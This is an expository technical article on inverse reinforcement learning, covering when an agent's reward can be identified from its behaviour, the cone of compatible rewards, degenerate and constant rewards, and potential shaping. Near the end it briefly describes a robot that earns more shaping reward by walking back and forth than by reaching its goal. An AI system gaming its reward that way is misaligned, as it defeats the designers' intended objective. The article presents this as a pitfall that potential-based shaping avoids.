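# Identifying Reward Functions from Optimal Behaviour: Ambiguity, Normalisation and Sample Lower Bounds

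## What it means to identify a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent pursues from how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, a numerical score for situations or actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can score. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference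 function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal, so it is consistent with any agent's behaviour, and watching the agent for longer does not rule it out. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, either exactly or up to a stated group of changes such as adding a constant. Most of the theory concerns which changes belong in that group, and which assumptions or extra evidence shrink it.

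### States, actions and values

The standard framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has $n$ states and $k$ actions. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in its current state $s$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. An MDP without its reward is called an environment.

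A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its value function is the discounted reward the agent can expect from each starting state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right].$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

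An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. That highest value, $V^*$, is the unique solution of Bellman's equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\right],$$

and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the quantity inside the brackets. There is a convenient test for optimality that needs no search over policies. Compute the action values of the policy itself; the policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it takes only actions whose value no other action exceeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses this condition to find a policy for a known reward. IRL holds the policy fixed and asks which rewards satisfy the condition.

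An example with two states and two actions shows most of what can go wrong. Action 1 always leads to state 1, and action 2 always leads to state 2. The discount factor is 0.5, the reward depends only on the state, and the agent always takes action 1. Suppose the true reward $(R(1), R(2))$ is $(1,0)$. Starting from state 1, the agent collects $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Starting from state 2, it collects $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. A single deviation to action 2 replaces a continuation worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ with one worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Action 1 is therefore better by 0.5 in both states, but an observer sees only that the agent chooses it, not the rewards, the values or the size of the difference.

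### Two models of behaviour

An observer can infer nothing about a reward from a policy without assuming something about how the agent derives its policy from the reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls this assumption the model of behaviour. Two such models are relevant here.

An exactly optimal agent takes only actions with the highest action value:

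$$\pi(a|s) > 0 \quad\text{only if}\quad a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

An entropy-regularised agent is noisy. It takes every action with some probability, and better actions exponentially more often:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q_\lambda(s,a')/\lambda\right)}.$$

Here $\lambda > 0$ is the noise level. The formula follows from giving the agent a bonus at each step of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action distribution, a measure of how spread out that distribution is. The values $Q_\lambda$ include future bonuses, so they differ from the ordinary $Q^*$. They solve a smoothed version of Bellman's equation in which $\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda)$ replaces the maximum. The agent's behaviour approaches optimal as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and uniformly random as $\lambda$ grows.

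In the two-state example, an exactly optimal agent keeps taking action 1 every time as $R(2)$ rises from 0 to 0.99, then switches completely once $R(2)$ exceeds 1. A noisy agent shifts gradually, so the frequency of its mistakes gives information about the size of the gap between its action values. With reward $(1,0)$ this gap is again 0.5, and the agent takes action 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5/\lambda})$, which is about 0.73 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and above 0.99 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

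Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions, the agent always picks its best option, but its payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts give the same choice probabilities when the shocks are independent, have mean zero and follow a Gumbel distribution of unit scale, and $\lambda$ is 1. The accounts then cannot be distinguished from any record of states and actions, so the choice between them does not affect identification. Rawat and Rust find the economists' account more natural for people, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

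### What the observer has to work with

In the simplest version of the inverse problem, the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it rarely visits. This assumption stands in for unlimited data, so observing the same agent in the same environment for longer cannot resolve any ambiguity that remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, justify the assumption by counting. As the record grows, the share of visits to state $s$ on which the agent takes action $a$ converges to $\pi(a|s)$, and the share of those occasions that end in $s'$ converges to $P(s'|s,a)$. The argument needs every state-action pair to keep recurring, which happens for a noisy agent if some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

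An exactly optimal agent gives no such guarantee. The agent in the two-state example enters state 1 after its first move and stays there, so a million steps of data contain no instance of action 2. An observer cannot tell from that record alone where action 2 leads, and needs a simulator, an experiment or prior knowledge to find out.

In practice, the observer has only finite data. Arora and Doshi define the practical problem in terms of a set of demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions, and an environment whose transition probabilities the observer may not know. Kang works with a log of separate triples (state, action, next state) drawn from an expert's behaviour, with no rewards recorded. If the transitions are unknown, the observer has to estimate both the policy and the environment from the same log, and errors in either estimate pass into the reward.

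Estimating the transitions from data also involves assuming that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct, which economists call rational expectations. A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed behaves much like one who dislikes bridges. Most of the theory assumes correct beliefs, and usually a known $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as well.

### Why the policy is not enough

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a given control law is optimal for some quadratic cost, and whether an observer could recover the coefficients of that cost from the law. He considered only linear systems with constant coefficients and a single control variable. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied his question to human operators,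 hoping to learn what they were trying to optimise. They already recognised the ambiguity, noting that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function, so the problem must exclude such cases to have a meaningful answer.

Russell (1998) later introduced the problem to machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and derives three algorithms for choosing among them. Two assume the policy is fully known, and the third uses a finite set of observed trajectories.

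Identifying an agent's reward is useful because its policy can go out of date when circumstances change. If the aim were only to reproduce what the agent does, a copy of its policy would be enough. Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic models in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. People's decision rules are their best responses to present circumstances, so a model built from those rules fails once a government changes the circumstances. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data give little indication of what buyers would do under a lower tax. A research team instead estimated the preferences behind existing purchases and computed how people with those preferences would respond to other tax rates. Russell similarly argued that even a slight change in a machine's environment can make a learned policy useless, whereas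 the reward still applies and the machine can use it to plan again.

That holds for the right reward, but not for every reward that fits the data. Suppose someone rewires the two-state example so that action 1 leads to state 2 and action 2 leads to state 1. An observer who copied the old policy predicts action 1. One who inferred the reward $(1,0)$ predicts action 2, since the agent wants to be in state 1. A third observer might have inferred that the agent gets 0.5 for taking action 1 in either state. In the original environment, this reward also puts action 1 ahead by 0.5 in both states, so it fits the data equally well, even if the agent is noisy. After the rewiring, however, this observer predicts action 1. The example rules out the third observer's reward only by assuming that rewards depend on the state alone, because the data cannot distinguish it from $(1,0)$.

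Rawat and Rust describe the same failure in a self-driving car. A reward inferred from city driving that does not separate the driver's preferences from the patterns of city traffic may work well in the city but badly on rural roads, much as a copied policy would. One remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also chooses which environments to use, which makes sense when changing the environment takes fewer resources than collecting expert demonstrations.

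### Four goals that look alike

Papers on IRL use the same name for different goals, so readers can easily take a positive result about one goal as a positive result about another.

The most ambitious goal is to recover the true reward, which means distinguishing $(1,0)$ from $(2,0)$ and $(5,4)$. Welfare comparisons require something close to this, because they depend on how much an agent gains and not just on what it chooses.

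To predict choices, it is enough to recover the reward up to harmless changes. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the value of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, or $2c$ in the example, so it alters no decision in any environment. Multiplying every reward by a positive number is also harmless for an exactly optimal agent, though at a fixed $\lambda$ it makes a noisy agent more or less noisy. Other changes are harmless only in some environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that entropy-regularised behaviour in one fixed environment identifies the reward up to potential shaping and changes on events that never occur under the expert's policy. Potential shaping takes any function of the state as a potential, and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Liking state 1 and liking action 1 differ by exactly such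 a term, and the rewiring shows how that difference can matter when the environment changes. A claim that a reward is identifiable "up to" certain changes is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environments in which those changes are harmless.

A third goal is to find any reward that reproduces the policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but that its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward. When the policy is deterministic and fully known, the task is trivial, since a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for all others works, though it merely restates the policy. This goal is still stricter than finding a compatible reward, meaning one under which the observed policy is optimal. The zero reward is compatible, but a planner that maximises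 it might take action 2 forever. Under the true reward $(1,0)$, that planner earns 1 from state 1, whereas the agent earns 2.

How to measure error also depends on the goal. Arora and Doshi point out that the learned reward can be far from the true one even when both imply the same behaviour. Counting the states where the policies disagree can instead understate the error, because one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task. They favour measuring how much value, under the true reward, the learned policy loses. This suits imitation, but an evaluator must know the true reward to compute it, and a loss of zero in the original environment does not guarantee a small loss in another.

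The remaining goal is to describe all compatible rewards, which together form the compatible set. This makes the ambiguity explicit without resolving it, so a user can decide how to handle it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* contrasts methods that pick an arbitrary member and plan with it with worst-case methods, which look for the policy that loses least if the least favourable member is the true reward. Estimating the whole set is also a different statistical task from estimating one selected member, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with a least-squares rule. In the two-state example, the compatible set is the half-plane $R(1) \ge R(2)$, which contains $(1,0)$, $(5,4)$ and $(0,0)$.

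## The set of rewards under which a policy is optimal

The half-plane $R(1) \ge R(2)$ is a special case of a condition that applies in any finite environment. Ng and Russell derived it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for deterministic policies and rewards that depend only on the state. Action names are arbitrary, so we can relabel them in each state to make the agent's choice action 1.

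### Deriving the inequalities

Write the reward as a vector $R$ with $n$ entries. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $n \times n$ matrix whose row $i$, written $P_a(i)$, lists the probabilities of moving from state $i$ to every state. The values of an agent that always takes action 1 satisfy

$$V = R + \gamma P_1 V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1, so the series $I + \gamma P_1 + \gamma^2 P_1^2 + \dots$ converges to it. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to state $j$ by an agent that starts in state $i$.

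Suppose the agent takes another action $a$ once, in state $i$, and then goes back to action 1. Its expected return is $R(i) + \gamma P_a(i)V$, compared with $R(i) + \gamma P_1(i)V$ if it follows the policy throughout. By the earlier test for optimality, the policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation gives a higher expected return in any state.

The agent collects $R(i)$ whichever action it takes, so that term cancels. So does the factor $\gamma$, provided it is positive. What remains is $P_1(i)V \ge P_a(i)V$, and substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

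$$\big(P_1(i)-P_a(i)\big)(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad\text{for every state } i \text{ and every action } a \ne 1.$$

Each step also works in reverse, so the rewards that satisfy these inequalities are exactly the compatible ones. (At $\gamma = 0$ the agent ignores the future, its actions change nothing it cares about, and every reward is compatible with every policy.)

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition without relabelling. They replace $P_1$ with a matrix $P_\pi$ whose row $i$ belongs to whichever action the policy picks in state $i$. When the reward also depends on the action, the immediate rewards no longer cancel. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, prove the corresponding condition,

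$$R_\pi - R_a + \gamma(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R_\pi \;\ge\; 0 \qquad\text{for every action } a,$$

where $R_\pi$ lists the rewards of the actions the policy takes and $R_a$ those of action $a$.

### Half-spaces and the cone

Everything in the state-only condition except $R$ is known to an observer who knows the environment and the policy. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gather the known part into a vector

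$$F_{ai} = \big(P_1(i)-P_a(i)\big)(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1},$$

so that each inequality becomes $F_{ai}\cdot R \ge 0$. Entry $j$ of this vector is the number of extra discounted visits to state $j$, counted from the next step, that the agent gains by taking action 1 instead of action $a$ this once. A reward is compatible if those extra visits are never a net loss.

For the two-state example, these quantities are

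$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-0.5P_1)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad F = (1,-1)\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = (1,-1).$$

Both states give the same vector, and the condition is $R(1)-R(2)\ge 0$. An agent that does not deviate gains one visit to state 1 and loses one visit to state 2. The discount factor does not affect this difference, because an agent that deviates returns to state 1 one step later. For the true reward $(1,0)$, the product $F\cdot R$ is 1, and multiplying by the $\gamma$ that cancelled earlier gives the gap of 0.5 between the action values.

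The inequality $F_{ai}\cdot R\ge0$ confines $R$ to a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary that passes through the origin at right angles to $F_{ai}$. There are $n(k-1)$ such half-spaces, some of which may coincide, and the compatible set is their intersection. If two rewards satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any non-negative multiple of either, which makes the set a convex cone. An average of compatible rewards is therefore compatible too.

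*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* points out that, because the cone is unbounded, the worst-case loss over it is infinite for every policy and a constant prior over it is improper. Amin and Singh keep each state's reward between a fixed minimum and maximum, which reduces the cone to a bounded polytope. With or without these bounds, testing a candidate reward takes $n(k-1)$ dot products, and linear programming can search the set.

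Suppose we add a third state, so that action $j$ leads to state $j$ for $j = 1, 2, 3$, and the agent always chooses action 1. This policy is optimal when $R(1)\ge R(2)$ and $R(1)\ge R(3)$. The rewards that satisfy both conditions form a wedge that, by symmetry, fills a third of the space. The observer learns which state the agent likes best, but not how it ranks the other two. For example, the rewards $(1, 0.9, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0.9)$ are both compatible with the policy, but they would lead to opposite choices if state 1 were unavailable.

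### Zero, constants and other degenerate rewards

The zero reward satisfies every inequality with equality. So does every constant reward, and the reason is that probabilities sum to one. Write $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector whose entries are all 1. Each row of $P_1$ sums to one, so $P_1\mathbf{1}=\mathbf{1}$ and $(I-\gamma P_1)\mathbf{1}=(1-\gamma)\mathbf{1}$. Applying the inverse to both sides gives

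$$(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}\mathbf{1} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{1}, \qquad F_{ai}\cdot c\mathbf{1} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\big(P_1(i)-P_a(i)\big)\mathbf{1} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}(1-1) = 0.$$

Amin and Singh reach the same result by expanding the inverse. They show that the vector of products, $v$, satisfies $v=\gamma v$, so $v$ is zero when $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

The calculation used only one fact about the environment and the policy, that the rows sum to one, so watching the agent in more environments never eliminates the constants. Amin and Singh add that a method guaranteed to recognise a constant reward would make mistakes elsewhere. An indifferent agent may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with real preferences would, and the method would have to classify both as indifferent. Amin and Singh therefore define success so that the method may output anything if the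 true reward is constant.

Constant rewards are always in this set because they make all actions equally good, and an exactly optimal agent may break ties in any way. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that this familiar example wrongly suggests that rewards are unidentifiable under every model of behaviour. An entropy-regularised agent with a constant reward maximises only its entropy bonus, so it chooses actions uniformly at random. If an entropy-regularised agent behaves in any other way, its reward is not constant.

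Some environments also have degenerate rewards that are not constant. For instance, the two-state example could be given an entrance state, from which the agent moves to state 1 or state 2 and to which no action returns. The agent collects the entrance's reward before any of its choices take effect, so the size of that reward doesn't affect its decisions. Every $F_{ai}$ has a zero in the entrance's position. In general, a state-only reward is degenerate exactly when it is orthogonal to every $F_{ai}$, because then all actions tie in every state.

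### Three regimes, once constants are out of the way

Whether a policy has any informative explanation depends on how the vectors $F_{ai}$ are arranged. Komanduru and Honorio treat them as points, assuming that none is zero, and treat $R$ as the direction at right angles to a plane through the origin. (In more than three dimensions the plane is a hyperplane.) The reward is compatible when no point lies on the wrong side of its plane. They then sort problems by where the origin sits relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all:

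- If the origin is in the interior of the hull, every plane through it has points on both sides, so no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal.
- If the origin is on the boundary of the hull, some planes keep all the points on one side, but each of them touches at least one point. Compatible rewards exist, yet under each of them some other action ties with the observed one.
- If the origin is outside the hull, some plane has all the points strictly on one side, so some reward makes the policy strictly optimal.

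Komanduru and Honorio exclude only the zero reward, which is not enough because constant rewards such as $\mathbf{1}$ are non-zero and always compatible. The case in which no non-zero reward is compatible therefore never arises. Geometrically, this is because $F_{ai}\cdot\mathbf{1}=0$ for every $F_{ai}$, so all the points lie in one $(n-1)$-dimensional subspace and their hull has no interior in $\mathbb{R}^n$.

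The problem arises for an agent that alternates between the states of the two-state environment, taking action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. Optimality in state 1 requires $V(2)\ge V(1)$, and optimality in state 2 requires $V(1)\ge V(2)$. The values must therefore be equal, so $R(1)=R(2)$, and only constant rewards are compatible with this policy. With $\gamma=0.5$, the points are $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ and $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac23)$, and their hull is the segment between them. A segment has no interior in the plane, so Komanduru and Honorio's definition puts this agent in the boundary case, as if it had a meaningful but ambiguous explanation.

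The fix is to remove the constants from both sides of the problem. Subtracting each reward's average over states leaves every product $F_{ai}\cdot R$ unchanged. We then test whether the origin is in the interior or on the boundary relative to the $(n-1)$-dimensional space of vectors whose entries sum to zero. In that space, the alternating agent's segment is an interval on a line with the origin inside it, so the agent is correctly classed as having no compatible reward left.

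All three cases occur in the three-state environment where action $j$ leads to state $j$:

| Position of the origin, constants removed | Example of a policy | Compatible rewards, constants included |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the hull | Cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 | $R(1)=R(2)=R(3)$ only |
| On its boundary | Alternate between 1 and 2; go from 3 to 1 | $R(1)=R(2)\ge R(3)$ |
| Outside the hull | Always go to 1 | $R(1)\ge R(2)$ and $R(1)\ge R(3)$ |

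The agent on the middle row evidently dislikes state 3, which the reward $(1,1,0)$ explains. No reward can explain why it keeps moving between states 1 and 2 when staying put would be just as good. In an environment with an entrance, removing the constants is not enough, because the entrance's reward is another meaningless non-zero candidate. The general remedy is to remove every degenerate reward and judge the hull within the span of the vectors $F_{ai}$.

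The oversight has little effect on the rest of Komanduru and Honorio's work. Their algorithm requires $F_{ai}\cdot R\ge1$, which no constant reward satisfies, and the margin $\beta$ in their strict separability assumption excludes constant rewards in the same way. In their follow-up, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they observe that differences between transition rows sum to zero and carry out their construction in $n-1$ dimensions.

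In the two-state example, all rewards on the correct side with the same scale differ only by a constant, as $(1,0)$ and $(5,4)$ do. Removing constants therefore leaves a single reward at each scale, whereas Komanduru and Honorio describe the strict case as having infinitely many rewards even after fixing the scale. The policy in this example determines the state-only reward as fully as choices could. With three states, removing constants still leaves ambiguity, as the unranked states 2 and 3 showed.

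The boundary case is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities, which shift the points and easily leave the origin inside or outside the hull. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that an observer would need infinitely many samples to solve such problems.

### Rewards that depend on the action

For rewards on state-action pairs there is a formula that produces every member of the compatible set. It comes from Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. A reward is compatible with $\pi$ if and only if, for some function $V$ of the state and some non-negative penalties $\zeta$,

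$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s') - \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi(a|s)=0\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for actions the agent never takes in that state and 0 for the rest. We can therefore construct a compatible reward by choosing a value for each state, subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state, and lowering the reward of unused actions by any amount.

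Every compatible reward has this form. If $V$ is the agent's value function under such a reward, then by definition $R(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$. Because the agent is optimal, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ equals $V(s)$ for actions the agent takes and is at most $V(s)$ for the others. Writing the shortfall $V(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ as $\zeta(s,a)$ and substituting for $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the formula.

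Conversely, the policy is optimal under the $R$ built from any $V$ and any non-negative $\zeta$. Every action the agent takes satisfies $R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')=V(s)$, so $V$ solves the equation that defines the agent's value function. That equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the agent's value function. The value of an unused action is $\zeta(s,a)$ below $V(s)$, so no deviation improves on the policy. If the policy is deterministic and all the penalties are positive, it is the only optimal policy. If the agent mixes several actions in a state, any other mixture of the same actions is also optimal, so the exact frequencies give no information about the reward of an exactly optimal agent.

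Metelli and colleagues note that the penalty term in the formula depends on the policy but not on the environment, while the terms in $V$ depend on the environment but not on the policy. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping, with $-V$ as the potential.

Both explanations of the two-state agent from earlier fit the formula. The state reward $(1,0)$ has $V=(2,1)$ and a penalty of 0.5 on action 2 in each state. The reward of 0.5 for taking action 1 in either state has $V=(1,1)$ and the same penalties. Action 2 is therefore worse by the same amount under both rewards, which differ only in how valuable each state is.

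Setting all the penalties to zero makes every action tie, whatever $V$ is. Such rewards are degenerate, though this may not be obvious from their values. With $V=(1,0)$, the agent in state 1 gets 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving to state 2; in state 2 it gets $-0.5$ for moving back and 0 for staying. An agent that starts in state 1 and stays there collects $0.5+0.25+\dots=1$. An agent that moves to state 2 and stays there gets 1 immediately and 0 afterwards. Every other plan from state 1 is also worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer any plan, even though the four rewards are all different.

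### States the agent never reaches

The derivation so far assumes that the policy is optimal from every state. If the observer knows only that the policy is optimal from the agent's actual starting point, the set of compatible rewards is larger. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* defines this larger set by requiring optimal choices only in the states the agent can reach under its own policy.

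Suppose the two-state agent starts in state 1 and stays there. Its reward is 1 for taking action 1 in state 1, 0.9 for taking action 2 in state 2, and 0 otherwise. Staying in state 1 is worth 2, while moving to state 2 and remaining there is worth only 0.9, so the observed behaviour is optimal. If the agent were placed in state 2, however, staying there would be worth 1.8 and returning to state 1 only 1. This reward therefore fails the test for always taking action 1, but no record of the agent's actual behaviour contradicts it. In the formula, an unreached state can have a penalty on all of its actions, not just on some.

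A more geometric description handles this case directly. Give each policy an occupancy measure $d$, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair from the given start. Its value is then proportional to the dot product $R\cdot d$, and the achievable measures form a polytope. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the compatible set as the rewards satisfying

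$$R\cdot(d_\pi - d)\ge0 \qquad\text{for every achievable } d,$$

which geometers call the normal cone of the polytope at $d_\pi$. These inequalities compare the agent with every other policy at once, not with one-off deviations. To fix the scale, the same paper keeps only rewards whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. That excludes zero, but the constant reward that gives $1/(nk)$ to every pair remains in the set.

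*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this cone as the sum of the potential-shaping rewards and non-negative combinations of further directions, one for each inequality that binds. In an ordinary MDP, the only inequalities require each state-action pair's share of the agent's time to be non-negative. They bind on the pairs the agent never uses, and they supply the penalties $\zeta$. A binding safety limit adds another direction. For instance, if a driver uses exactly the fuel allowance, the observer can add any positive reward for burning fuel, because the driver might want to burn more but be unable to.

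### Counting the free parameters

A reward on state-action pairs is a table of $nk$ numbers. For a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, the formula also has $nk$ parameters: $n$ free values in $V$ and $n(k-1)$ penalties, one for each unused action. Each compatible reward comes from exactly one choice of these parameters, since $V$ must be the agent's value function and $\zeta$ the shortfall of each action. Knowing the full policy therefore only restricts the signs of $n(k-1)$ parameters, and the set of compatible rewards still has dimension $nk$.

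With 10 states and 4 actions, the table has 40 entries, of which 10 correspond to unrestricted values and 30 to nonnegative penalties. There are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, a little over a million, and each has its own cone. Because every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, these cones cover the whole 40-dimensional space, overlapping only where actions tie. Observing the policy narrows the reward to one of these cones. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* finds that the cones generally take up different shares of the cube of rewards between $-1$ and 1, so a uniform prior over that cube favours some policies over others.

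An exactly optimal agent reveals more about its reward when it uses several actions in a state, because each additional action forces one penalty to be zero and removes one dimension from the set of compatible rewards. If the agent uses $m$ state-action pairs in total, $n+nk-m$ parameters remain. If it uses every action in every state, only the $n$ values in $V$ remain, and all compatible rewards are degenerate.

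Restricting rewards to states alone brings back Ng and Russell's inequalities. The formula must then give the same reward for every action in a state, which fixes the penalties:

$$\zeta(i,a) = \gamma\big(P_1(i)-P_a(i)\big)V.$$

Requiring these to be non-negative is equivalent to $P_1(i)V\ge P_a(i)V$, the inequality from the start of the derivation. Only the $n$ values in $V$ remain free, and they must satisfy up to $n(k-1)$ constraints. For some policies, such as the alternating agent's, only a constant $V$ satisfies them. A state-only reward can therefore fail to explain what an agent does. Some reward on state-action pairs always explains a deterministic policy, since it can simply penalise every action the policy doesn't take ($V=0$ with every penalty equal to 1). An observer who allows rewards to depend on actions therefore cannot test from a single policy whether the agent is optimising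 anything.

If rewards depend only on the state, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can greatly change the set of compatible rewards. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with a fixed number of steps, where the formula has a separate value function for each step and no discounting. In one of their examples, the agent's action leads to state $s_+$ with probability $1/2+\varepsilon/4$ and otherwise to $s_-$, but the observer estimates the probability as $1/2-\varepsilon/4$. The action therefore appears to make $s_+$ less likely than the alternative does, when it actually makes it more likely. The true compatible set requires $R(s_+)\ge R(s_-)$, and the estimated one requires the opposite. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, the true set contains a reward of 1 for $s_+$ and $-1$ for $s_-$.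 Moving this reward function into the estimated set requires changing at least one of these values by 1 or more, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If rewards may also depend on the action and the step, a small adjustment to the action's immediate reward compensates for the error, so the set changes only slightly.

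## Changes to a reward that behaviour cannot reveal

The compatible set describes the ambiguity for one environment and one policy. Another way to describe it is to list the changes to the true reward that leave the agent's behaviour the same. Some of these changes preserve behaviour in any environment, while others do so only if the transitions, the discount factor or the starting state stay fixed.

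A few of these changes are possible only if the reward can depend on the next state, so from here on we write it as $R(s,a,s')$. Within one environment, the extra argument doesn't affect behaviour, because Bellman's equation uses only an action's average reward, $\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)R(s,a,s')$. But that average can change if the transition probabilities change.

### Constants, scaling and potential shaping

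If the process never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward shifts the value of every policy equally, so it doesn't change the behaviour of optimal or noisy agents, whatever the transitions and $\gamma$. If some states are terminal and the agent receives no reward after reaching them, a positive constant encourages it to delay termination and a negative one encourages it to terminate sooner.

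Multiplying every reward by $c>0$ likewise preserves the ranking of all policies, in every environment and at every discount factor. The scale affects behaviour only if the agent is noisy. In the two-state example with $\lambda=0.5$, doubling the reward $(1,0)$ raises the probability of action 1 from 0.73 to 0.88. But an agent with reward $cR$ and noise $c\lambda$ behaves exactly like one with reward $R$ and noise $\lambda$, as we can check by multiplying the smoothed Bellman equation by $c$. An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ therefore cannot distinguish stronger preferences from less noise.

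Potential shaping takes any function $\Phi$ of the state and sets

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0) \;\longrightarrow\; -\Phi(s_0) \quad\text{as } T\to\infty.$$

Shaping lowers the return of every path from $s_0$ by $\Phi(s_0)$. All action values in a state $s$ fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the gaps between them stay the same. The smoothed values $Q_\lambda$ also fall by $\Phi(s)$, so a noisy agent keeps the same action probabilities. None of this depends on the transition probabilities, so shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same $\gamma$. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward is the special case $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$.

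*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies rewards that designers add to guide a learning algorithm. If a designer rewards a robot for each step towards a goal but doesn't penalise steps away from it, the robot may collect more reward by walking back and forth than by arriving. A bonus derived from a potential avoids this problem because its discounted total depends only on where the robot starts. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with suitably different estimates of its action values, so shaping does not change the goal.

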